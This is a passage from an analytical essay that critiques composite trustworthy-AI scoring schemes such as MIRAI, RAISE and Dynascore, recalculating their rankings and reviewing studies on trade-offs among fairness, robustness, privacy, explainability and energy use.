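Average, weighted by class = 0.8884 × 0.941 + 0.1116 × 0 = 0.836

XGBoost, the SVM and the transformer all have an accuracy of 0.888 and an F1 score of 0.836. The match indicates that MIRAI uses the class-weighted version of F1.

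None of the three models always gives the same answer. The SVM and the transformer have gaps in precision between men and women, so each must have flagged at least a few patients. XGBoost has no gap in precision, error rates or positive predictions, which is what we would see if it flagged nobody in the test data. But the HopSkipJump attack reduced its accuracy, so its answer can change when records are altered.

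The other models are hardly more useful. The MLP, which ranks first on Diabetes, has an accuracy of 0.884 and an F1 score of 0.838. Together with the class shares, these figures imply that it found roughly 2% of the patients who were readmitted. The decision tree found roughly 15% of them but also flagged about 13% of the patients who were not readmitted, so it did little better than chance.

A model that makes the same prediction for everyone satisfies demographic parity by definition, as *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) points out. If it predicts that no patient will be readmitted, it also has no gap in error rates between men and women, because it misses every readmitted patient in both groups. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports more generally that a model can satisfy demographic parity and have equal error rates only if the groups have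 equal base rates or the model has no predictive value.

Men and women in this dataset have almost equal readmission rates. XGBoost's accuracy differs between them by 0.004, which is exactly the difference in their readmission rates if the model makes the same prediction for every patient. A useful model could therefore also have scored close to 1 for fairness, and a hospital can't tell from the score whether its model is useful or makes the same prediction for everyone.

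The other dimensions reward a constant prediction as well. Suppose a seventh candidate were a single line of code that always answers "not readmitted". It would score 0.9993 for fairness and practically 1 for sustainability. It would score 1 for robustness, since no attack could change its answer and its predictions would never drift. Even with the lowest explainability and privacy scores of the six real models, its total would be

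(0.4312 + 0.9993 + 1 + 1 + 0.5144) / 5 = 0.789

That beats the MLP's 0.778, so the line of code would rank first. Its explainability score is generous, because SHAP would give every feature a contribution of 0, leaving nothing to grade in most of the tests. But the line of code would still rank first with an explainability score of 0.38.

RAISE may have the same problem. Its three networks have F1 scores between 0.8374 and 0.8379 on Diabetes, again close to the 0.836 of a constant prediction, and all three get a perfect 1.0000 for the accuracy gap under attack. If the networks hardly ever predicted a readmission, that robustness score means little, and training them to equal F1 scores only made them equally poor at identifying readmissions.

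Evaluators can detect models that always make the same prediction by using balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class. With two classes, such a model scores 0.5 because it gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong. Fairlearn's worked example *Credit Loan Decisions* uses this measure because 78% of the people in its data do not default, so a model that always predicted "no default" would be 78% accurate. Neither RAISE nor MIRAI reports balanced accuracy.

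### Scores for missing results

Averaging requires a score for every metric, even one that doesn't make sense for a particular model. For example, the randomisation tests scramble a network's learned weights, but decision trees have no layers of weights. Yet in MIRAI the decision tree, XGBoost and the SVM each have a randomisation score of exactly 0.5000 on all three datasets, while the neural networks' scores range from 0.37 to 0.75. The nine identical scores look like a default value, although the paper doesn't mention one.

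A value of 0.5 may seem neutral, but it helps a model whose rivals score lower and hurts one whose rivals score higher. The MLP scores between 0.56 and 0.73 on these tests, so it gains on the three non-neural models. Randomisation makes up a quarter of explainability and therefore a twentieth of the total. That is enough to decide close contests. If we leave the tests out for all six models, the leading totals change as follows:

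| Recalculated without randomisation | XGBoost | SVM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.7783 | 0.7678 | 0.7725 |
| German Credit | 0.7045 | 0.7340 | 0.7335 |
| Census Income | 0.6844 | 0.7173 | 0.7037 |

XGBoost ranks first on Diabetes, and the SVM narrowly ranks first on German Credit. The MLP no longer ranks first on any dataset, so both its published wins depend on tests that may never have been run on its main competitors.

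XGBoost's precision gap of 0 on Diabetes may also be a default value. Precision is undefined for a model that flags nobody, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes. If XGBoost flagged no men and no women, the software must have filled in a value for precision to get a gap of 0.

The transformer did flag someone, and its precision gap of 0.50 lowered its fairness score to 0.9155. A few patients can produce a gap that large. If a model flags two women, one of whom is readmitted, and one man who isn't, its precision is 0.5 for women and 0 for men. Without the precision metric, the transformer would score 0.9986 on fairness and XGBoost 0.9992.

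The handbook quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous" because it lets people believe that the data are complete. It recommends documenting each method used to fill in values and measuring how reliable those values are. A dash in MIRAI's tables would have shown that a model had no result.

### What survives the recalculations

The winner on each dataset depends on which calculation we use:

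| Highest total | Diabetes | German Credit | Census Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | MLP | MLP | SVM |
| Recalculated without sustainability | TabResNet | MLP | Transformer |
| Recalculated after removing the transformer | XGBoost | MLP | MLP |
| Recalculated after adding a model 100 times as expensive | TabResNet | MLP | Transformer |
| Recalculated without randomisation | XGBoost | SVM | SVM |

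The MLP is among the top three in all fifteen cases, so the recommendation to consider it is better supported than any claim about which model is best. On Diabetes, though, no ranking means much because the models find so few of the patients who return. The transformer does poorly on German Credit in every version, even when the amount of computing doesn't count. Many of the other differences are tiny, and the paper gives no margins of error.

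Some findings don't depend on the averaging. The transformer uses the most resources on every dataset. If the scaling is as it appears, it emits about nine times as much carbon as TabResNet and hundreds of times as much as the MLP. The SVM has the highest privacy score on all three datasets. The paper's warning that a good F1 score doesn't guarantee a good profile also holds, and the Diabetes results support it more strongly than Nguyen and colleagues seem to have intended.

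MIRAI lets users set their own weights, and 0.2 is only the default weight. A bank that thinks sustainability has too much influence can reduce its weight, but it would first have to notice that sustainability has a much wider range than the other dimensions. The handbook adds that equal weights are still weights, and that they can disguise the lack of any empirical basis for choosing them. Changing the weights also can't correct a default value or stop a score from changing when another candidate is added.

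A stronger reply is that Nguyen and colleagues publish every dimension score and nearly every metric behind it, which is why outsiders can find these problems. They also report accuracy and F1 separately and present MIRAI as a complement to them, so they never claim that a high total makes a model useful. However, the paper doesn't say that 88.8% of the patients in Diabetes were not readmitted, and without that figure an accuracy of 0.888 looks respectable.

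## Do the dimensions really conflict with one another?

Some dimensions do conflict, but a table of scores can't show it. A trade-off in the strict sense exists only when improving one dimension worsens another. In RAISE, the transformer always uses far more computing power than the MLP, but it is fairer only on some datasets. The two networks differ in many ways, so a bank can't tell from these results whether making a model fairer would make it use more computing power.

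Some trade-offs are mathematically unavoidable. For example, several common fairness criteria are incompatible under realistic assumptions, as Zehlike and colleagues note. Other trade-offs come from a particular training method, and a different method may shrink or remove them. The bank has to decide which dimension matters more when a trade-off is unavoidable, but otherwise it can look for a better method.

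### A fair cut-off and a robust cut-off

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that fairness and robustness conflict in one simple setting. The model classifies each case by comparing a single score with a cut-off. The two classes are the same size, but the scores are more spread out in one than in the other. The model counts as fair if it makes errors equally often in both classes.

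Suppose a bank's score averages 40 for people who would default, with a standard deviation of 5, and 60 for people who would repay, with a standard deviation of 10. The formulas in the proof give three different cut-offs, depending on what the bank wants. The last column assumes that somebody can shift every score by 5 points in the wrong direction.

| Goal | Cut-off | Defaulters approved | Repayers rejected | Average error rate after tampering |
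|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 46.7 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| Fewest errors | 48.3 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.3% |
| Fewest errors after tampering | 51.2 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 23.0% |

Because the repayers' scores are more spread out, more of them fall on the wrong side of the most accurate cut-off. To equalise the error rates, the bank has to lower the cut-off towards the tight cluster of defaulters around 40. Many defaulters then score just below it, and 37% of them would pass after a 5-point change. With the robust cut-off, only 11% would.

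The bank can't avoid this conflict as long as it uses one score and one cut-off and the classes have unequal spreads. If the spreads were equal, all three goals would lead to the same cut-off of 50. A score that separated the classes more clearly would reduce the errors in every row. The groups compared in the proof are the two classes, so the result doesn't apply directly to comparisons between men and women.

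Tran and colleagues studied neural networks experimentally, training them on photographs of faces with a penalty for unequal error rates between ethnic groups. As they raised the penalty, the gaps shrank, but the average example moved closer to the decision boundary, where a small change flips the prediction. Attacks overturned correct predictions up to 9% more often than in networks without the penalty.

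Standard losses grow without limit as a prediction gets worse, so a few badly misclassified cases can move the decision boundary a long way. When Tran and colleagues capped the loss at 1, their fair models became more robust, so part of the conflict in their networks came from the training method.

### Cats, cars and adversarial training

The same conflict appears when developers start with robustness. The main defence against attacks is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered examples labelled with the right answers. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with equal numbers of ten kinds of object. The table gives error rates under ordinary and adversarial training.

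| Class | Unaltered photographs | Photographs under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% → 34.8% | 100% → 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% → 26.9% | 100% → 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% → 6.4% | 100% → 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% → 6.1% | 100% → 34.3% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy most for cat images and gave them the least protection. Xu and colleagues explain this with nearly the same two-class setting as Tran and colleagues. Compared with the most accurate cut-off, a robust one reduces errors in the compact class, which is easier to classify, but increases them in the spread-out class. In the bank example, moving to the robust cut-off cuts errors among defaulters from 4.8% to 1.3% but raises them among repayers from 12.1% to 18.9%.

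In the CIFAR-10 table, the accuracy gap between cats and cars under attack grew from 0 to 48 percentage points, but it started at 0 only because the ordinary network got every attacked photograph wrong. Accuracy under attack rose for every class, yet a fairness metric based only on the gap would score the unprotected network higher. On unaltered photographs, however, accuracy on cats fell.

Later studies found the same pattern. *GF-Score* (2026) cites gaps of more than 30 percentage points between classes in accuracy under attack. It also lists remedies from 2021 onwards, most of which change each class's weight in training or the strength of the attacks on it. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) adjusts the class weights during training and reports fairer robustness. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) instead adds a penalty designed to protect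 the worst-off class. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), the aim of this research is to narrow the gaps without giving up much robustness.

These remedies suggest that ordinary adversarial training makes the gaps larger than necessary. But most of this work compares types of objects, not groups of people. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) is an exception. It tested adversarial training on income, reoffending and credit records, and argues that fairness and robustness can support each other.

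### A map of the conflicts

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, examined every pair of five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty. For each pair, Cresswell found published examples of harm in both directions. These are the examples for the four properties that also appear in MIRAI:

| Pair | Harm in one direction | Harm in the other |
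|---|---|---|
| Fairness and robustness | Fairness methods can move examples closer to the decision boundary | Adversarial training can widen gaps between classes |
| Fairness and explainability | Rebalancing the data can distort which features seem important | Explanations can be more accurate for some groups than for others |
| Fairness and privacy | Checking fairness usually requires sensitive data | Privacy methods can widen gaps in accuracy |
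| Robustness and explainability | Outside image recognition, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful | An attacker can change an explanation without changing the decision |
| Robustness and privacy | Adversarial training can make it easier to tell whose records the model learned from | Privacy methods tend to weaken robustness, although the evidence is mixed |
| Explainability and privacy | Explanations can help reveal whose records the model learned from | Privacy methods can make explanations less faithful |

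Cresswell deliberately leaves most positive interactions out of the map, so it can't show how often a method helps two properties at once. It also omits energy use.

Some of these conflicts are hard to avoid. For example, a bank can't directly compare its treatment of men and women unless it knows each person's gender. Other conflicts, such as the one between privacy and fairness, depend heavily on the method.

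Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can influence a model. The usual training method caps each record's contribution to every update and then adds random noise. Records from a small group that the model predicts badly would normally contribute the most, so the cap reduces their influence the most and the model learns less about that group. For example, a cap of 1 leaves a typical record's contribution of 0.5 unchanged but cuts a contribution of 4 by three quarters.

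Cresswell illustrates the danger with an imaginary bank whose specialist teams each check one property of a credit-card model. The fairness team approves the model. The privacy team then asks for better protection, the developers retrain the model with differential privacy, and nobody repeats the fairness test. Months later, the bank is in the news for refusing cards to financially secure women. Cresswell recommends remeasuring every property whenever developers change a model to improve one.

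Another privacy method may have the opposite effect. Pagliari and colleagues applied differential privacy to the data instead of the training, by generating artificial records with noise and training ordinary models on them. Models trained without this protection tended to have the largest gaps between men and women, possibly because noise blurs the link between gender and the other columns. However, noise also made the models less accurate, and a model that barely distinguishes between people will treat groups alike. The two results also concern different gaps, since the capped updates widened gaps in accuracy, while Pagliari and colleagues chiefly tried to reduce gaps in favourable predictions.

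### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can test whether one dimension affects another by changing a single part of the training and measuring all the dimensions again. Kemmerzell and Schreiner did this in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI* (2024). They tried several changes, each meant to improve one property, using four sets of photographs for gender classification. In an earlier paper, *Towards a Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy AI in Facial Analysis* (2024), they had combined such measurements into overall scores for face-analysis models.

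| Change to the training | Accuracy | Explainability | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient alignment | worse | better | worse | better | worse |
| Differential privacy | worse | worse | worse | mixed | better |
| Data augmentation | better | better | slightly worse | better | slightly worse |

Local gradient alignment trains a network so that its gradients point in similar directions for similar inputs. This makes explanations steadier, so explainability and robustness plausibly improved together. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training photographs, came closest to improving everything.

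Methods designed to improve fairness did so only for the most biased models. They made all the others less fair, less explainable and less robust. This result isn't a trade-off, because the developer gains nothing. A bank should therefore measure how biased its model is before applying such a method, and again afterwards.

The experiments support the view that the dimensions interact, but they don't show that improving one changes another by a fixed amount. Local gradient alignment and data augmentation both raised explainability and robustness, yet one lowered accuracy and the other raised it. Results from photographs are also a poor guide to loan applications, because a developer can mirror a photograph without changing what it shows, but there is no equally safe way to alter somebody's income and debts.

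### Explanations that work better for some groups

A model can treat two groups alike even when the explanations of its decisions are more accurate for one of them. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) tested six explanation methods on three datasets for such differences. Some methods, including SHAP, were more prone to them than others. If the explanations make sense to loan officers for only one group, the officers may trust the model's advice only for that group.

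Faults in the data can also cause gaps in explanation quality between groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) created artificial datasets with different faults and explained the resulting models with LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one decision. The gaps were large when a group's training data did not represent the members the model later had to judge, or when the link between a feature and the outcome differed for that group. They were much smaller when one group merely had fewer records or a variable was missing. A bank with gaps of this kind may need better data on the group rather than a new explanation method.

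Explanations can also fail to reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, as Cresswell notes, so the bank still has to compare outcomes between groups.

Explainability can support fairness when explanations are designed to draw attention to unfairness. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions without help, with an AI's advice, and with advice plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer. The study is small, but it examined people's decisions with the AI, which scores for the model alone don't cover.

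### How much energy do fairness and robustness cost?

De Martino, Voria and colleagues (2025) measured how fairness methods affect energy use in *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability of ML-enabled Systems*. They trained four types of model on four tabular datasets, once without any fairness method and once with each of six methods. They ran every combination 30 times, for a total of 3,360 runs. The table gives averages for two of the datasets. The approval gap is the demographic parity difference.

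| Dataset and method | Approval gap | Energy for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, no fairness method | 0.22 | 280 J | 0.86 |
| Adult income, Exponentiated Gradient | 0.014 | 5,300 J | 0.80 |
| Adult income, Reweighing | 0.16 | 270 J | 0.85 |
| German Credit, no fairness method | 0.14 | 30 J | 0.75 |
| German Credit, Exponentiated Gradient | 0.0095 | 1,500 J | 0.72 |
| German Credit, Prejudice Remover | 0.076 | 23 J | 0.78 |

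Exponentiated Gradient nearly closed the gap on both datasets but used 19 times as much energy on the income data and 50 times as much on German Credit. It trains the model repeatedly, changing how much different errors count each time, and then combines the results. Reweighing changes the weights of the records before training, which uses almost no extra energy, but it closed only a small part of the gap.

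Exponentiated Gradient's energy use is large in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms. It uses 5,300 joules, or about 1.5 watt-hours, which would run a 10-watt lamp for nine minutes. Whether fairness seems to conflict with sustainability therefore depends on the normalisation. Suppose an evaluator compares only the first two rows of the table and gives fairness and sustainability equal weight. If they divide energy by the larger of the two values, the fairer model scores 0 for sustainability and averages 0.49, against 0.86 for the other model. If they instead compare emissions with an average person's daily emissions, both models score almost 1 for sustainability, and the fairer model averages 0.99, against 0.89 for the other.

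Robustness also takes extra computing. In adversarial training, the software creates an attack for each training example. If the attack takes ten steps, every training step needs about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) note in *Implementing Responsible AI* that adding altered examples also enlarges the training set. Adding differential privacy would require much more computing still, according to Cresswell, because the software then has to process each example's contribution separately.

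Explaining predictions takes extra energy each time the bank uses the model. Suppose one prediction takes 0.002 watt-hours, and SHAP explains it by running the model on 1,000 altered copies of the application. The explanation then takes about 2 watt-hours, a thousand times as much as the prediction. But the energy needed depends on the model and the explanation method. For a linear model like the bank's in earlier sections, SHAP needs only a few multiplications.

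Developers can try to save energy by compressing a model, for instance by setting many of its weights to zero. But the compressed model may lose accuracy mostly for a small group. If 50 of 1,000 customers belong to a rare group and accuracy falls from 80% to 60% only for them, overall accuracy drops by just one percentage point. Tran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing weights affected some groups more than others.

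Compression doesn't always save energy either. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) measured the energy that AI models used while answering test questions. In the worst case, storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 made it 8.2 times slower and raised its energy use 4.3 times. A developer who chose the smaller format to save energy might have accepted a loss of accuracy without saving any.

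Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes one part of a tabular model's training and measures explainability, fairness, robustness and energy together. De Martino and colleagues leave out explainability and robustness, and Kemmerzell and Schreiner leave out energy. A bank that wants to know how a fairness method affects all four in its own model has to run that test itself.

### Trade-offs that better tuning removes

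On the German Credit dataset, Prejudice Remover narrowed the approval gap, used less energy and raised accuracy, all by statistically significant amounts. This seems to contradict Sanderson and colleagues, who conclude from the literature that fairness measures never improve accuracy and usually reduce it.

In theory, a fairness requirement can't raise the accuracy of the best possible model, because the models that satisfy the requirement are a subset of all models. If a fairness method does raise accuracy, the original model wasn't the best one available. De Martino and colleagues used default settings instead of tuning each model, and the German Credit dataset has only 1,000 records. On such a small dataset, a penalty can stop a model from learning accidental patterns. A bank that had tuned its original model well might have found a smaller gain in accuracy, or a loss.

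Sanderson and colleagues describe a similar effect for robustness. When the training set is small, methods that protect a model against attacks may raise its accuracy because they discourage it from learning accidental patterns. With a large training set, the model has fewer such patterns to begin with, and the same methods tend to lower accuracy. They also give an example of robustness helping fairness. A text model that gives the same answer after someone swaps "he" for "she" is more robust to changes in wording and treats men and women more alike.

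Poor tuning can also create an apparent trade-off. Pagliari and colleagues ran 2,000 trials on each of five datasets and looked for the best model by various criteria. On hospital data for predicting whether seriously ill patients survive, the most accurate model had an accuracy of 0.977 and a gap of 0.026 between men and women. The model they list as fairest had a gap of 0 and an accuracy of 0.255. They present this as a significant loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness.

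But a yes-or-no model that is right 25.5% of the time would be right 74.5% of the time if we reversed all its answers, and the gap would stay at 0. Losing 72 percentage points of accuracy was therefore unnecessary. Another model from the same trials had an accuracy of 0.956 and a gap of 0.005, so the gap shrank by four fifths while accuracy fell by about two points. Any trade-off between those two models is small.

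Across all their trials, the relationship between accuracy and the gap even changed direction. In this table, a positive correlation means that more accurate versions of a model tended to have larger gaps:

| Type of model | Income | Reoffending | Loan default | Bar exam | Hospital survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.44 | −0.35 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| XGBoost | 0.52 | 0.87 | −0.28 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
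| Neural network | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 | −0.57 | 0.03 |

On the loan data, accuracy and fairness improved together for logistic regression and XGBoost but not for neural networks. However, these correlations include many poor models. Accuracy and fairness may have improved together only because badly tuned models were both inaccurate and unfair, and the best models may still face a trade-off.

Suppose a bank has one model that is fair but easy to attack and another that is robust but unfair. The bank doesn't yet know whether a single model could be both fair and robust. To check for a real conflict, it would have to tune both models with equal effort, repeat the training several times, and look for a third model that does well on both dimensions.

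### Do simple models have to be less accurate?

People often assume that a bank must give up accuracy to get a model that is cheap to run and easy to explain. The results from Pagliari and colleagues support this on some tabular datasets and not on others. For reoffending, the most accurate of all their models was a decision tree. On three of the other datasets, a cheaper model came close in two cases and fell well behind in one:

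| Dataset | Most accurate model | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital survival | XGBoost: accuracy 0.977, 3.0 mg of CO₂ | Decision tree: accuracy 0.956, 0.7 mg |
| Bar exam | Neural network: accuracy 0.949, 97 mg | XGBoost: accuracy 0.946, 0.8 mg |
| Loan default | Neural network: accuracy 0.999, 256 mg | Random forest: accuracy 0.848, 14 mg |

On the bar-exam data, the neural network emitted 128 times as much carbon as XGBoost for an advantage of 0.003. But XGBoost's gap between men and women was exactly 0, so it may have predicted that everybody passes. On the loan data, the neural network's lead of 15 percentage points would matter to any bank, but an accuracy of 0.999 is unusually high for predicting defaults, and one of the columns may have revealed the outcome.

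The study is weaker evidence about explainability because Pagliari and colleagues assigned each type of model a rank from 1 to 3 instead of testing any explanations. Decision trees and logistic regression were ranked 1, and neural networks were ranked 3. Simpler types of model therefore counted as more explainable by definition, and a decision tree with hundreds of branches would have received the same rank as one with three branches.

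## Can another way of combining the dimensions do better than an average?

Other rules can limit how far a high score on one dimension makes up for a low score on another, or can work without weights. But no rule can rank a fairer model against a more sustainable one until somebody decides how much fairness matters relative to sustainability. The rules differ mainly in where that decision enters the calculation.

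### The geometric mean and the minimum

The geometric mean multiplies the dimension scores and takes a root, which for four dimensions is the fourth root. The MLP's score on German Credit in RAISE becomes

(0.5412 × 0.9003 × 0.9855 × 0.9139)^(1/4) = 0.814

The minimum rule is simpler and uses only the lowest dimension score. Applied to the profiles published by Nguyen and Do, the three rules give:

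| German Credit, recalculated except for the first row | MLP | TabResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, as published | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.640 |
| Geometric mean | 0.814 | 0.720 | 0.570 |
| Minimum | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.248 |

The order is the same in every row, so the choice of formula doesn't affect the ranking of these networks. The three rules also give matching rankings within each of RAISE's other two datasets.

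The formulas do differ in how they trade one dimension for another. With equal weights, a gain of 0.01 in sustainability always makes up for a loss of 0.01 in fairness under the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean depends on percentage changes instead, so the same gain counts for more when the score is low. If the transformer's sustainability rose from 0.248 to 0.258, its fairness could fall from 0.940 to 0.903 without changing the geometric mean.

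This effect is most extreme at zero, because one zero makes the whole product zero. In MIRAI, Nguyen and colleagues give the transformer a sustainability score of 0 on all three datasets, so its geometric mean is also 0, even on Census Income, where it is the fairest and most robust model. If its sustainability score on Census Income were 0.01, its geometric mean would rise to 0.29, while its arithmetic mean would rise by only 0.002. The zero probably means only that the transformer was the least sustainable of the six candidates.

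One remedy is to shift the scores away from zero before multiplying. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) rank 135 countries on how responsibly they govern AI. When they tested a geometric mean, they added 50 points to each component score and subtracted 50 from the result. With two equally weighted components, a country scoring 100 and 0 would get 0 from a plain geometric mean, 37 from the shifted one and 50 from an arithmetic mean. But the result depends on the size of the shift, which is another choice, and a shift of 10 would give 23 instead of 37.

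Under the minimum rule, a high score on one dimension cannot make up for a low score on another, but 0.5 for explainability counts the same as 0.5 for fairness. Explainability scores are low for every network in RAISE. In all nine results, the lowest score is for either explainability or sustainability, so fairness and robustness would not affect any of the overall scores.

### Dominated models and the Pareto front

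On German Credit, the MLP dominates TabResNet, meaning that it scores higher on all four dimensions, so no set of positive weights would put TabResNet first. All three rules still rank TabResNet second and the transformer last. Neither of the other networks dominates the transformer, because it is the most explainable and the fairest of the three. It would rank first if the bank cared only about fairness and robustness and gave fairness more than 71% of the weight.

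An average with positive weights never places a dominated model above the one that dominates it, but it can place a dominated model above other models. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because if the MLP became unavailable, the bank would have to choose between TabResNet and the transformer, neither of which dominates the other.

The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Finding it requires no weights or common scale, because the evaluator only compares models within each dimension. The method works best with few dimensions. In *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2022) compared search systems on cost and on accuracy, which was scored by how near the first relevant result was to the top of the list.

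| Search system | Accuracy | Cost per million searches | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.7 | $0.04 | yes |
| BT-SPLADE-S | 35.8 | $0.07 | yes |
| BT-SPLADE-L | 38.0 | $0.45 | yes |
| SPLADEv2-distil | 36.9 | $3.08 | no |
| PLAID ColBERTv2 | 39.4 | $4.03 | yes |
| ColBERTv1 | 36.1 | $183.60 | no |

A buyer can rule out ColBERTv1, because BT-SPLADE-L is more accurate and costs about a four-hundredth as much. The front also shows the price of each improvement. Spending three cents more than BM25 costs nearly doubles the accuracy, while going from BT-SPLADE-L to PLAID ColBERTv2 multiplies the cost by nine and adds 1.4 points of accuracy. Whether those points are worth the money depends on the buyer. The costs are estimates, and the accuracy figures come from separate papers.

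Adding a dimension usually makes the front larger. For example, a version of PLAID ColBERTv2 that runs on a graphics processor costs $10.20, and a cheaper version is just as accurate, so the cheaper one dominates on cost and accuracy. But the graphics processor version answers in 12 milliseconds instead of 32, so it joins the front when speed is included.

With MIRAI's five dimensions, the Pareto front eliminates almost no models. It contains all six models on Diabetes and German Credit and five of the six on Census Income. The exception is the decision tree, which the MLP dominates and which the published average ranks third. If the dimensions were unrelated, the chance that one of two models dominates the other would be 1 in 2 with two dimensions but only 1 in 16 with five.

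Useless models can also be on the front. The one-line program that always predicts "not readmitted" would be on it for Diabetes, because no real model matches its perfect robustness score.

Domination can depend on tiny differences, too, such as the MLP's lead of 0.0007 over TabResNet in fairness on German Credit.

### Minimum requirements, then a ranking

A minimum requirement removes any model that falls below it before the ranking starts, as ComplAI's thresholds do. Suppose the bank requires at least 0.85 for fairness and 0.70 for robustness on German Credit. TabResNet fails on robustness, and the MLP and the transformer pass. The bank then needs a second rule to choose between those two. Ranking them by fairness would put the transformer first, while ranking by sustainability or by the average would put the MLP first.

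The bank must also decide where to set each requirement. A minimum fairness score of 0.90 would admit the MLP, which scores 0.9003, and exclude TabResNet, which scores 0.8996, although chance could easily reverse such a small difference. If the score included all six fairness metrics, TabResNet would pass and the MLP would fail.

Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, suggest setting thresholds with statistical tests, so that a bank reacts only to differences that chance is unlikely to explain. This helps with small test sets. But a bank can't use a statistical test to decide how much unfairness is acceptable, and with a million records even a harmless gap would be statistically significant.

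Requirements are easier to justify in the original units. "An approval gap of at most 5 percentage points" means the same thing whichever models the bank compares, but the meaning of a required MIRAI sustainability score can change with the candidates, because the score apparently depends on the most resource-intensive one.

Adeleke and colleagues use a milder penalty for governments that deploy AI systems posing unacceptable risks. They multiply the country's total by 0.96 for one such system, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. They aim to prevent good results elsewhere from fully offsetting the misuse. But a country with 80 points and four such systems still gets 72, more than a country with 70 points and none.

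### Weights are exchange rates

In an average, a weight sets how much gain on one dimension makes up for a loss on another, as the OECD and European Commission's handbook on composite indicators explains. People often read it as a measure of importance instead. With equal weights in RAISE, a model can widen its average gap between men and women by 10 percentage points without lowering its score if it also cuts its resource use by a tenth of the largest network's, a trade few banks would accept if it were described to them that way.

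Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli measure a dimension's influence on the ranking as the fraction by which the variance of the total score would shrink, on average, if that dimension were held fixed. When the relationship between the dimension and the total is linear, this fraction equals their squared correlation.

In MIRAI's Census Income results, sustainability has a correlation of 0.94 with the total, although its weight is 0.2. Fairness has a correlation of −0.76, so the fairer models tended to get lower totals. Most of this negative correlation comes from the transformer, the fairest and most resource-intensive of only six models. If a bank raised the weight of fairness slightly, fairer models would still tend to rank lower.

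### Dynascore: estimating the exchange rates

An evaluator could try to estimate the exchange rates between dimensions from data. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) did this for language-processing models in *Dynaboard*. Researchers uploaded their models to Dynaboard, a platform from Facebook AI and Stanford, which ran them all on the same hardware and measured performance, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. Fairness was the share of predictions that stayed the same after the software changed names or gendered words. Robustness was the share that stayed the same after it added typing errors or paraphrased the text.

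The method borrows an idea from economics, the marginal rate of substitution, which is the amount of one good that a consumer would give up for a unit of another. To estimate it, the software sorts the models by performance and compares each with the next:

exchange rate for metric M = average of |difference in M| / |difference in performance|

Dynascore = sum over all metrics of weight × M / exchange rate

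Performance has an exchange rate of 1. If the rate for memory is 0.5 gigabytes per point, each gigabyte saved counts as two points of performance. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other four metrics get an eighth each. Users could change the weights to re-rank the models. When they moved some of the weight from accuracy to speed and memory, FastText, a small and fast model, rose from last place to third in sentiment analysis.

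Ma and colleagues gave performance half the weight because they feared that equal weights would favour useless but efficient models. Their own results support this. The "majority baseline" in the table gives the same answer to every question:

| Sentiment analysis | Performance | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore | With five equal weights, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 | 68.5 |
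| FastText | 53.32 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 | 59.8 |
| Majority baseline | 35.93 | 100 | 100 | 57.94 | 71.1 |

The baseline would beat every real model with equal weights, and whenever performance had less than about 25% of the weight. Even with half the weight on performance, it ranks above FastText, which performs much better. RAISE and MIRAI give predictive performance no weight.

The estimated rates also have a weak basis. They come from the models developers happened to build, and nobody asked users what they would give up. When one model beats the next on both metrics, there is no trade-off, but the formula still computes a rate from the difference. RoBERTa, for example, outperformed T5 by 0.54 points and used 4.92 gigabytes less memory, which the formula turns into a rate of 9.1 gigabytes per point. Without that pair, the average rate for memory would fall from 2.4 to 1.1, and each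 gigabyte saved would count for more than twice as much.

Ma and colleagues call their exchange rates a starting point for users to adjust and acknowledge that the scores change as new models arrive. The method also fails when all models perform equally well. RAISE matched its networks on F1, so differences of less than 0.01 would determine every exchange rate. On German Credit, fairness and sustainability would become almost worthless.

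In 2022, the industry consortium MLCommons took over Dynabench, the website that hosted Dynaboard. Later that year, Santhanam and colleagues recommended Dynascore as a promising basis for ranking search systems because its weights make a set of values explicit.

### Do SAFE's dimensions share a unit?

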